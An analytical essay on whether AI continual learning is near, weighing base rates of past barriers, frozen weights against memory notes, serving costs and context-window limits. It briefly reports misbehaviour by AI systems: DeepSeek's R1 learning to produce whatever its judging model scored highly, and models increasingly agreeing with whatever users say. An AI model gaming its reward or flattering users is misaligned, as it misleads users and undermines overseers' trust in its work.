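In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. How confident should this person be that it will rise tomorrow? The obvious method is to divide the number of sunrises by the number of days, but then three sunrises would be enough for complete certainty. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report on when AGI might arrive, explains Laplace's alternative. If something has succeeded *s* times in *n* trials, then

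probability of success next time = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the real trials, so three sunrises out of three give a 4/5, or 80 percent, chance of a fourth. The formula follows from assuming, before any trials, that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

For AI, each past barrier is a trial, and each one that fell is a success. The counts below are illustrative because there is no agreed list of barriers.

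| How one counts | Fell | Total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate barriers | 8 | 8 | 0.90 |
| The same eight, plus four still standing | 8 | 12 | 0.64 |
| Three independent events | 3 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Three independent events, plus four still standing | 3 | 7 | 0.44 |

An optimist could count eight fallen barriers: Winograd schemas, Marcus and Davis's prompts, LeCun's table, learning new tasks from a few examples, the first ARC puzzles, school word problems, competition mathematics, and models correcting their own errors. But the count depends on how finely the barriers are divided. Someone could split common sense into knowledge of food, furniture, weather, clothing and so on until there were 98 fallen barriers, and the rule would then give 0.99 without any new evidence.

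Those eight also belong to three families, and progress within a family tends to come all at once. A model that learns to write out its steps gets better at school problems and competition problems together. Even three may be too many, because all three relied on the transformer and on pre-training with a great deal of text. They could be counted as a single success, for which Laplace's rule gives 0.67. An optimist could accept this grouping. If one recipe removed all these barriers, the important question is whether that recipe can also produce continual learning, and Laplace's rule can't be used to answer it.

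The count of twelve adds four barriers as failures: models' tendency to invent facts, their vulnerability to inputs designed to fool them, their need for vast amounts of data, and the difficulty of training them on work that nobody can check by rule. People can reasonably dispute whether each of these still stands or was ever a barrier to AGI. But anyone who merges the eight successes into three should keep the failures in the total, which lowers the estimate to 0.44.

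With so few cases, the result also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Before any evidence comes in, the rule gives every new thing a 50 percent chance. Davidson considers this the rule's main problem when applied to AGI, because nobody in 1956 should have expected even odds of AGI in the first year. Even odds are less absurd for a barrier that has no deadline. Still, if a forecaster started at 10 percent and held that estimate just as loosely, three successes out of three would raise it to 64 percent, compared with 80 percent under the rule.

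### Barriers that may still be standing

Language models still make false statements with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports on a test of factual questions by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In November 2026, the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly was 4.2 percent, from a Google model not yet on sale. That minimum matters because a model can avoid most false statements by declining to answer. Voss also cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Much of that increase may come from more lawyers using AI, so it is poor evidence about the models.

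Models also sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish something harmful under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated an earlier test of this on five newer models, with about 40,000 answers from each. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented 3.63 percent of the packages it mentioned, compared with 3.59 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier test. The best result hadn't improved in two years, though the five newer models didn't include the strongest ones of late 2026.

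*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) helps explain why by separating requests for code that theory shows to be impossible from requests with a plausible but nonexistent name. The figures are the share of requests on which models of different sizes made something up.

| Type of request | Smallest models (up to 7 billion weights) | Largest models (80 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible | 0.84 | 0.32 |
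| Plausible invented name | 0.88 | 0.61 |

A larger model can work out that a task is impossible, but a plausible name gives it much less to reason from, because it has to know whether the thing exists. These size groups contain different families of model, so size may not explain the whole difference. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss make a cleaner comparison, because they differ mainly in size. On plausible names, the larger one made things up 80 percent of the time and the smaller one 79 percent. So scaling seems to have reduced hallucination, but size alone seems to do little about what remains.

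It is harder to say whether inputs designed to fool a model are a barrier that has fallen. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes a famous case. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple program could alter reading-comprehension questions so that they fooled the best neural networks but not people. A leading system scored 81 on the ordinary questions and 39 on one altered set. Two years later, a newer model scored 69 on that set, making about half as many errors.

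That weakness was shrinking, but Bowman points out that a test built from a model's own mistakes can never show that the model makes none. If a test includes only questions the model got wrong, the model will score zero by construction, so on the strictest definition this barrier will remain until models are perfect. A fairer test uses questions that earlier models got wrong. Google's Humanity's First Exam is close to that, and the top five models got at least 96 percent of it right on a single try. But an attacker who can experiment on the current model has an easier job than the exam's writers did.

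The need for vast data is the clearest example of an earlier barrier that remains. Amodei called it "a genuine puzzle" when he spoke to Patel, but guessed that it doesn't matter. He may well be right for most skills. But if so, developers have worked around the barrier by paying for the data, and the optimist can't count it as one that scaling removed.

### Which barriers people remember

When a barrier falls, researchers publish a paper with a date and a score, and the press often covers it, but nobody announces that a barrier has stood for another year. Anyone who recalls past barriers in conversation, as Amodei did, will therefore tend to think of the ones that fell.

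Long-standing barriers also tend to change names. In 2024, Aschenbrenner listed the lack of long-term memory among the things holding models back. A year later, Patel's essay made "continual learning" the usual name for much the same gap, though researchers had by then been working on catastrophic forgetting for decades. Someone who tracks barriers by name might drop memory as an old complaint and add continual learning as a new one, and the record would then miss a barrier that had lasted.

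Bad predictions are also more fun to repeat than good ones. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, argued in 1967 that a computer-controlled mechanical arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, called this the best of his curious arguments, and robots have since played table tennis against people. Dreyfus's broader claim, that the AI of the 1960s wouldn't lead to general intelligence by steady improvement, turned out to be right about that kind of AI, but it is much less fun to repeat.

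Bowman describes an opposite bias, underclaiming, in which researchers keep citing the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. Papers still cited Jia and Liang's result years later as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although it came from before the era of pre-trained language models. Bowman also looked at ten papers on the limitations of pre-trained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median paper came out nearly three years after the model it examined.

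Those three years could make a big difference. On one version of the Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while its successor DeBERTa got 96 percent. A researcher could have swapped one for the other with almost no extra work. Bowman explains that developers routinely check that a new model can still do what the last one did, but few people recheck the last one's failures. Some barriers therefore fall unnoticed, so a complete list would contain more successes than people remember.

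It is hard to tell from anecdotes which bias is larger. A better method is to retest every weakness that researchers have documented, whether or not it was later fixed. Gubailovsky reports in a Russian article, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), that Stanford researchers have done something like this. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses had become worse, including the tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

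"Nearly half" is far from eight out of eight, though it doesn't quite fit continual learning either. Most documented weaknesses are much smaller than what is claimed here, that an ingredient is missing, and many of those that remain may be only a few years old. A small fault might be easier to fix than a missing ability, or it might last longer because no company bothers to work on it. But this is the nearest thing to a proper base rate, since the researchers started from a list of problems rather than a list of successes. It also includes weaknesses that grow as models improve, an outcome Amodei's history leaves out.

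### Eventually, or within three years

A barrier that is 90 percent likely to fall might still take thirty years. Amodei forecast a year or two for continual learning, so the optimist also needs evidence from the record about how quickly barriers fall.

None of the three barriers in the first table fell within three years of its starting date, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.20. With the more favorable dates, common sense and reasoning both fell within three years, which raises it to 0.60. Another estimate allows for the time that has already passed. Patel published his complaint in June 2025, so three years from now it will be four and a half years old. Two of the three barriers had fallen by that age, one of them only just, which again gives 0.60. With only three cases, moving one date by a few months can change the forecast by 20 percentage points.

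A deeper problem with Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on how time is divided into trials, which it shouldn't. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and gets a one in three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Her assistant has the same evidence but treats it as ten one-year trials, and gets 48 percent.

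Sevilla and Erdil's solution is a formula that gives the same answer for any unit of time. For something that hasn't happened in *T* years, it simplifies to

probability that it happens within the next *t* years = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

This formula suits a barrier that has not yet been overcome, but using it requires choosing when continual learning became a barrier. The table shows the chance that it will be overcome in the next three years for different starting dates.

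| The clock starts with | Years standing | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's essay, June 2025 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Aschenbrenner's list, June 2024 | 2.5 | 55% |
| The discovery of catastrophic forgetting, 1989 | 37 | 8% |

The table shows that renaming an old problem can make it look eight times as likely to be solved soon, but none of these figures is a serious forecast. The formula ignores how many people are working on the problem, which is far more than in 1989, and how much computing power they have. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that the formula does worst when the observation period is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait. Both may be true of a clock that starts in 2025.

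The delays in the record are also too short, because of what statisticians call censoring. Suppose doctors want to know how long patients live after an operation, and they average the survival times of those who have died. The average will be too low because it leaves out the patients who are still alive, and these are the ones who lived longest. The record likewise leaves out the delays for barriers that are still standing, because they have no end date.

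The three delays in the first table are 3½, 4½ and 9 years, so the median is 4½. Two other barriers haven't fallen yet. Lake and colleagues criticized neural networks in 2015 for needing too much experience, and that is still true eleven years later. Jia and Liang's kind of attack has been around for more than nine years. Nobody knows how long either barrier will last, but both have already lasted longer than 9 years, so including them raises the median to 9 years, double the original figure.

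Those two may not belong on the list, and leaving them out restores the shorter figure. The Stanford average of 16 months has the same problem, since it covers only weaknesses that have disappeared. If slightly more than half remain, the median time for all of them isn't known yet, but it must be longer than the typical time for those that disappeared quickly.

### Which past cases continual learning resembles

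These calculations all depend on putting continual learning in the same reference class as the barriers on the list. But a case usually belongs to many reference classes. Someone estimating the chance that a particular flight will crash could use the crash rate for all aircraft, for that model, or for that airline over the past ten years, and would get different answers.

The optimist's reference class is roughly "objections to scaling neural networks since 2012", the year a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of the well-known objections in that class have failed, so base-rate estimates of 0.8 or 0.9 look reasonable. A pessimist could instead choose "AI programmes that people expected to succeed by doing more of the same", which have a very poor record.

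Expert systems are one example. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists such as doctors and chemists and turned their answers into thousands of if-then rules. The programs were often useful in one narrow field, but adding rules never made them generally intelligent.

Cyc was a much larger attempt at the same thing. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written a program that explored mathematics on its own, rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, and then stopped finding anything interesting. He concluded that AI needed far more knowledge. In 1984 he had people start writing down common sense by hand, and predicted that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would start learning by reading and running its own experiments. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Lenat repeatedly predicted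 that the breakthrough was close, but it never came.

People did find some uses for Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a company called Lucid was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a question in ordinary English, and the system was meant to explain the logic behind each match. So more knowledge made Cyc more useful, but it didn't lead to Cyc learning for itself, which is close to what Patel now asks of language models.

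Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the mistaken belief that early success shows a project is on the way to its final goal. An example would be concluding that a hill path leads to the sky because each step takes you higher.

Some people think AI labs are repeating the pattern more closely than they realise. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that companies spend billions of dollars on having experts write questions and example answers for training. He compares this to "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", with the experts supplying examples of their reasoning instead of rules. He argues that if models need so much help with each skill, they still lack the core of learning that AGI would require. The comparison has some force, but an expert system could only apply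 the rules it had, whereas language models also improve at tasks their trainers never wrote examples for.

The optimist's best reply is that neural scaling has measured trends, which the older programmes lacked. Lenat could count the statements in Cyc, but this measured the work that people had put in. Developers of language models can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and this has improved along a smooth curve as computing power has grown. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says its author expected the curve to start bending at around 100 billion weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the curve continued as before. The essay also guessed, from the graphs available in 2020, that models would beat tests like WinoGrande by the time they had 10 trillion weights. Three years later, Llama 2 scored 80 percent on WinoGrande with less than a hundredth of that number. A programme that meets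 forecasts like these is in a better position than one whose founder keeps promising a breakthrough.

The reply is stronger for pre-training than for the reinforcement learning (RL) that came after it. Patel accuses people of "laundering the prestige of pretraining scaling" when they expect the same from RL, for which he knew of no well-established public trend. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that RL might need a million times more computing power for a gain as large as the step from one GPT model to the next. Two months later, Amodei told him that Anthropic does see such a trend. The mathematical results of 2026 favour Amodei, since they came long before anyone could have increased computing power a millionfold. Even so, a trend in test scores is less secure than a trend in predicting text, because people choose the tests.

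The two reference classes also suit different conclusions. Other objections to neural networks are the natural comparison for a forecast that continual learning will be solved, since past progress can reasonably support a prediction about the next step. The failed programmes are a better comparison for the claim that AGI is close, because in each of them people drew conclusions about the final goal from real progress. Davidson's report shows how much the choice of reference class matters, even when made carefully. He used several classes of past technology to estimate the yearly chance of AGI at the outset of AI research, and his range still ran from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

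Measured trends would help most if they covered continual learning itself. A laboratory could record how much a model improves at a job over six months of work, then repeat the test with larger models. If the improvement grew steadily with size, the optimist could extend that curve instead of arguing from earlier barriers such as common sense and mathematics. Existing curves show how well models perform using what they learned before release.

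## Frozen weights as a difference in kind

A critic can accept that earlier barriers fell to scaling and still deny that this is evidence about continual learning. On this view, the earlier disputes were about what a network could do with its weights frozen after training, whereas continual learning requires the weights to keep changing. If that is right, continual learning belongs in a different reference class, and an estimate of 0.8 or 0.9 based on past barriers doesn't apply to it.

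### A function and an update rule

In mathematical terms, a released language model is a fixed function:

answer = *f*(*w*, *x*, *c*)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *x* for the user's request, and *c* for everything else in the context window. After release, *x* and *c* vary but *w* does not.

The critics of neural networks in effect doubted that any setting of the weights *w* would let *f* resolve ambiguous pronouns or solve competition problems. Training searches for such settings, and scaling makes the search bigger. Each time a barrier fell, training had found a setting that the critics doubted existed.

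Continual learning needs something else, a rule *U* that changes the weights after each experience *e*:

new *w* = *U*(old *w*, *e*)

In a frozen model, *U* always returns the old weights. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that a client wants invoices in euros, then opens a new session on Friday and asks for an invoice. If nothing from Monday is in the context window, the model will give the same answer as if the client had wanted dollars. Weights that give the right answer for a client who wants euros give the wrong one for a client who wants dollars, so no amount of training before Monday can solve the problem.

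*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) gave AI agents tasks that depended on earlier sessions and checked that nothing in the tasks leaked the answers. Without a memory, even Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 completed none of them, as the critic's argument predicts. The critic concludes that a long record of finding good values of *w* is no evidence about whether anyone will find a good *U*.

### Do the earlier barriers fit?

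The argument about invoices is sound, but the critic's account of the past is too simple. It fits common sense well but not multi-step reasoning, because no setting of the weights will let a transformer answer a long enough problem immediately. Models learned to reason anyway by writing out their steps, which let *c* change during the work, so nobody had to find a *w* that could produce the answer immediately.

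Learning from a few examples is an even better precedent for the optimist. Teaching a network a new task usually meant training it, which changes *w*. GPT-3's training produced a single setting of *w* with which the model could learn some new tasks from examples in *c*.

An optimist can try the same move over months instead of minutes. Let the model keep notes, *m*, and read them at the start of each session:

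answer = *f*(*w*, *x*, *m*)

new *m* = *M*(old *m*, *e*)

Friday's invoice comes out in euros because the system's behavior can change even though its weights, *w*, never do. If the model writes its own notes, *w* also determines how good the note-taking rule *M* is. Whether the system can keep improving for six months then depends on whether a suitable *w* exists, and training can search for one. The critic's argument therefore fails unless continual learning requires the weights to change.

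### Learning by mechanism and by result

People use "continual learning" to mean either a mechanism or a result. The mechanism is a change in a system's weights in response to its experience in use. The result is a system that keeps improving with experience without losing earlier skills, wherever it stores what it has learned.

By the first definition, a frozen model can't learn continually, and no experiment could show otherwise. But this does little for the critic's case, since someone would still have to show that AGI needs changing weights. By the second definition, a frozen model with a good enough memory would qualify, and testing could show whether any model does.

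Patel describes continual learning both as a result and as a mechanism. The goal in his June 2025 essay was a result, an AI video editor that after six months would understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a person would. In August 2026, he wrote that "you have to accumulate the experience into the brain", which is a claim about mechanism. He may be right that the result requires the mechanism, but his saxophone example supports this better for physical skills than for office work.

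Some researchers already test for continual learning without requiring a model's weights to change. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 and NetHack, a long dungeon game in which players usually die and start again, as "continual learning benchmarks". It runs existing models on both, giving them a memory they can search and process with code. A model does well if it can use what it learned from much earlier failures.

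A formal definition doesn't settle the matter either. According to *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply this definition to AI products and point out that some problems don't meet it. A program that has completely solved checkers, for example, has nothing more to learn about winning. Most real work does meet it, because an agent's actions change its surroundings, the world also changes on its own, people change their goals, and situations come up that training never covered.

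These are good reasons to think that something in the agent must keep changing, but they don't show which part. In the formal theory, learning means moving from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another, so whether a frozen model can learn depends on what counts as a policy. If each setting of the weights is a policy, a frozen model has one policy forever and has stopped learning. If a policy consists of the weights and the notes together, the same model adopts a new policy, and so learns, whenever its notes change.

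### An amnesiac, a nightly update and a filing cabinet

*Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) compares language models to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on tattoos and Polaroids. Judged by mechanism, Leonard doesn't learn, but judged by results, whether he learns depends on the job. With excellent notes, he could get steadily better at looking after a list of clients, where most of the lessons are facts. Aubakirova and Bornstein doubt that notes could teach anyone to tell a tumour from a harmless mark on a scan, because people can't fully describe the difference in words. But notes can include pictures, and a model could save old scans with their diagnoses and learn from them in context.

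Leonard also has trouble knowing which of his notes to trust. *When Does Memory Help?* includes cases in which a user renegotiates an amount over several sessions. Two of the newest models found and quoted the updated amount but completed fewer of the tasks than their memory would have allowed, perhaps because the requests resembled a scam. This was only one test of 50 episodes. Still, someone who remembers agreeing to a change has less reason to suspect it than someone who finds a note about it.

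A model that its developer retrains every night on the day's work qualifies as a continual learner by mechanism, and also by result if it is better the next morning. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, the blogger nathom considers a slower version, in which Anthropic adds successful programming sessions to the training of a new model every month. Nathom thinks this might produce very powerful coding agents, but wouldn't call it continual learning. It is hard to say how short the interval would have to be. A commenter on Patel's essay who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027* described a gradual path, with extra training every week and eventually every day, and called the early versions "janky".

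A narrow version of frequent retraining already exists. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developer trains it with reinforcement learning on users' responses to its suggestions, and each round of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. So updating a model's weights after release can improve it, at least when users' responses provide a clear score.

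But Cursor Tab pools the experience of all its users, which wouldn't satisfy Patel. When one customer's clients want invoices in euros and another's want them in dollars, a single set of weights can't serve both unless the context window shows whose invoice it is. To learn one person's preferences, the system needs either notes about that person or a private set of weights.

Aubakirova and Bornstein also imagine a filing cabinet with infinite space and a perfect index. They say it has learned nothing because it never had to compress its contents, and compression makes a model look for general patterns. They are right about a cabinet that only retrieves. It will do no better on a case that isn't in its files than it did on its first day, so it also fails the definition by result.

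However, a fixed program can do more with its storage than look things up. The software that trains a language model does not change during training, but it stores and revises the model's weights, and the software and weights together learn. A system can therefore learn even if one part of it never changes, provided that what it stores helps it with new cases.

Frozen models can store more than facts in this way. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with the *PRO-LONG* software, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze game, it first wrote a route-finding program, then others for combat and for predicting patrol movements. It also wrote one to check its predictions against its observations. ARC Prize's games are small and follow fixed rules, which makes them much easier to capture in code than an audience's taste.

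### What a score of zero measures

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by its mental abilities rather than the paid work it can do, and requires those abilities to be at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It scores models out of 10 on each of ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which the paper describes as the capability to continually learn new information.

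The example questions from Hendrycks and colleagues define long-term memory by its results. A user might ask for an address mentioned earlier in the day, a summary of yesterday's draft of a novel, or a balance sheet in the format agreed that week. A frozen model with good notes could answer all three. But they call using huge context windows in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. They say it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights instead.

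The zero therefore depends on which aids a model may use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, treats it as an open question whether memory, tools and prompting are comparable when people and machines take such tests. People also rely on written notes. If saved notes count, a model that keeps them could earn some points. If they don't count, every frozen model will score zero, however capable it is, and the score adds little information beyond the fact that the model's weights are frozen.

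The overall score also makes the gap look small. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent and still have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent when equal weighting lets it make up the points elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with averages that let strengths offset weaknesses less. One such average, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so in its plain form a single zero makes the overall score zero.

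In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the dimensions. GPT-5's score of zero dates from October 2025, so it can't show how well the models of late 2026 remember with the best available tools.

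Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, doesn't think the zero calls for a wholly new kind of AI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott sort future advances into ordinary engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of pre-trained transformers. They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap in the scores except continual learning. They thought that would need a breakthrough, but probably not a paradigm shift. By their account, continual learning is harder than the other remaining gaps but about as hard as reasoning, which models have since learned to do well enough to solve open problems.

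### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt replies to Patel that people learn at work in much the way models learn through reinforcement learning. This reply doesn't depend on notes. Greenblatt accepts that the weights may have to change, but points out that developers already have a rule for changing them in reinforcement learning, which is a version of *U*. They could keep running it after release, using feedback from colleagues and the model's own judgement.

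AI is still worse than people at judging its own work and at learning from each trial, but Greenblatt considers these shrinking differences of degree. Judging its own work is hard because the model's judgements have to stay reliable when it trains on them. DeepSeek ran into a related problem when R1 learned to produce whatever the model judging it scored highly. Greenblatt thought a little extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't turned this into an easy product.

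This is the best answer to the claim of a difference in kind, because it shows that *U* isn't an unknown. But a difference of degree can be enormous. By Greenblatt's own rough figures, a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and the largest training runs would soon use 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. He argues that if AI could learn as efficiently as people do, using similar computing power per lesson, that much computing would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman systems. Even if a rule differs from human learning only in degree, it is no use for learning a video editor's job if it needs millions of attempts, as R1-Zero's did, because an editor may finish only a few videos a week.

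The gap is much smaller for learning in the context window. On ARC-AGI-3, with its earlier reasoning preserved, Astra used on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the median person who completed the level. In these games at least, a frozen model needed less experience than people did. This fits Greenblatt's suggestion in 2025 that better continual learning might come from in-context learning. His claim that the gaps are shrinking is therefore easier to support for learning that does not change the weights.

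### Why companies freeze the weights

Since developers have a rule for updating weights, freezing them is partly a choice. Freezing protects the model from catastrophic forgetting and malicious users, and makes the product easier to test and control. Aubakirova and Bornstein, investors who survey startups in this field and so have some reason to be optimistic about it, describe the line between training and release as "a safety, auditability, and governance boundary". A company can test a frozen model once and know that customers will get the same model, but if the weights change every day, earlier test results may no longer apply.

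Aubakirova and Bornstein list other dangers, which they regard as open problems and not as proof that continual learning is impossible. Further training on a narrow, harmless subject can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Private details from conversations could also end up in the weights, where they are much harder to filter out than in a database, and no one has a reliable way to remove them.

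Patel adds in his August 2026 essay that almost all current methods for making models behave well assume frozen weights. Many proposals for regulating AI do too, because they rely on checks before release. He suggests that governments inspect companies every month or quarter instead. He also expects continual learning to give companies a reason to release models early, since the models would improve through use, and to make it harder for customers to replace a model that has spent months learning their business.

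Lyft shows that a company will let a system learn after release if the benefit is large enough. Behdin and colleagues report that since 2021 Lyft has matched drivers to passengers with an algorithm that updates itself from the outcomes, which brings in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested it extensively before using it worldwide. The algorithm has a much narrower task than a language model, and a bad match does limited harm.

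Companies are cautious about updating the weights of deployed models partly because updates currently damage models in ways that are hard to predict. This matters for forecasting because a change in incentives wouldn't fix that problem. If cost and caution were the only obstacles, continual learning could arrive quickly once customers wanted it enough.

### The cost of private weights

Patel estimates that giving one user a private set of weights might make the computing more than 100 times less efficient. The reason is that chips normally serve many users at once. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use a single reading to produce one token for each of thousands of users. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture by the head of the chip company MatX, works out how many users this takes. Let *N* be the total number of weights, *n*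 the number that the model uses for each token, and *B* the number of sequences it is writing at once, called the batch size. Then, roughly,

time to read the weights = *N* / reading speed

time to calculate = *B* × *n* / calculation speed

The chip is fully busy when the two times are equal, which happens at

*B* = (calculation speed / reading speed) × (*N* / *n*)

The first ratio is about 300 on most of the chips used for AI. By Pope's figures, DeepSeek V3 uses 32 of its 256 experts (blocks of weights) for each token, so the second ratio is 8 and the batch size is 2,400. That may be too low, since Pope also says the model has about 700 billion weights with 37 billion in use, which makes the second ratio 19 and the batch size about 5,700.

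A user with private weights can't split the time spent reading them with other users. For a single sequence, the chip needs to read only the *n* weights in use, but reading a weight takes about 300 times as long as calculating with it. The chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for weights, and each token takes about 300 times as much chip time as in a full batch. The real slowdown is smaller, because the chip also has to read each user's own context, which takes just as long when weights are shared. Patel's figure of more than 100 is therefore reasonable. At that rate, work that costs 10 cents on shared weights would cost at least $10 on private ones. A large company could avoid most of the extra expense, because its staff and AI agents might keep thousands of sequences running on the same weights.

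Patel's estimate applies only if learning changes all the weights. As Transformer explains, developers often use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model frozen and adds a small number of trainable weights. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, for example, has 16 million. Its adapter might consist of two smaller tables, 4,000 by 10 and 10 by 4,000, whose product the model adds to the original. Together they contain 80,000 weights, or 0.5% as many. The chip can still read the base model once for all users and then read each user's small adapter.

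Aubakirova and Bornstein report that a model with 8 billion weights and the right add-on module can match one with 109 billion on targeted tasks. If such a small module can hold six months of experience in a job, private learning need not be very expensive, and the base model keeps its original skills. But a module that works for one targeted task may be too small for everything an employee learns in that time.

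## Whether learning in context can replace changing the weights

A company wouldn't need private weights if everything its AI learned on the job fit into the context window. One frozen model could serve every customer, reading each customer's history as text. Amodei thinks this may be enough for most purposes, perhaps all. Whether he is right depends on how much text a model can use well, and on whether what people learn at work can be written down.

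### How much experience fits in a window

Suppose a person reads, writes and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, which is nearly 30,000 words. A window of a million tokens then holds

1,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 25 days

At the same rate, six months come to about 7 million tokens and three years to about 44 million.

Most leading models still have context windows of about one million tokens. *Context window and pricing comparison*, from September 2026, lists 1,000,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, 1,050,000 for GPT-5.6 and 1,048,576 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. LM Market Cap's *Large Context Window AI Models* lists two million for xAI's Grok 4.20. Most models would need a window seven times as long to hold the six months that Patel's video editor needed.

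Context windows have also stopped growing quickly. They went from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in three years, as Patel reminded Amodei in their February interview. But Google's window is the same size in Gemini 3.6 Flash as it was in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Meta claims a far larger window of ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but AI Central's *The million token models* reports that the model's recall gets worse past one million in independent tests. The start-up Magic announced a prototype with a window of 100 million tokens in August 2024 but never released the model to the public, according to LLM Reference's *Concepts & capability filters*.

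The engineering problem Amodei sees in longer context windows is largely memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text, so long contexts fill up the chips' memory. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that on leading open-weight models, a token produced late in a long context can cost up to seven times as much as an early one.

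Price is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so reading three years of someone's work once would cost about $440, if the context window could hold it. That is cheap compared with training a new employee but expensive for answering one email, although providers can lower the cost of rereading by storing the results of the first reading.

### What happens as the window fills

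The advertised length of a context window is only how much text the model will accept. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that finding a fact, combining many facts and reasoning in several steps can each break down at a different length.

Models are now good at finding facts in long texts. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, the standard test of long contexts, as largely saturated, and GPT-5.4 scores between 93 and 95 percent on it. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open models on harder tasks, using texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, which fit easily into the leading models' context windows. Many models did well on the easiest versions of these tasks, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks got harder.

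Accuracy can fall in much shorter texts too. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a specialised model that chooses among fixed options. All three did worse as the text grew and made least use of evidence near the middle. Jev was right 93.5 percent of the time on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 percent of the time at around 20,000, which is half a day's experience at the rate above. The longer examples may have contained harder questions, but that wouldn't explain why the position of the evidence mattered.

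When Patel raised this kind of decline, Amodei suggested that it happens when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with a long one. If so, training on longer texts should help. But models are still bad at combining many scattered pieces of evidence, which learning a job can require. A model can find a single fact, such as "this client wants invoices in euros". To learn an audience's taste, however, it has to combine hundreds of small reactions that each reveal little.

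### Notes, retrieval and the systems view

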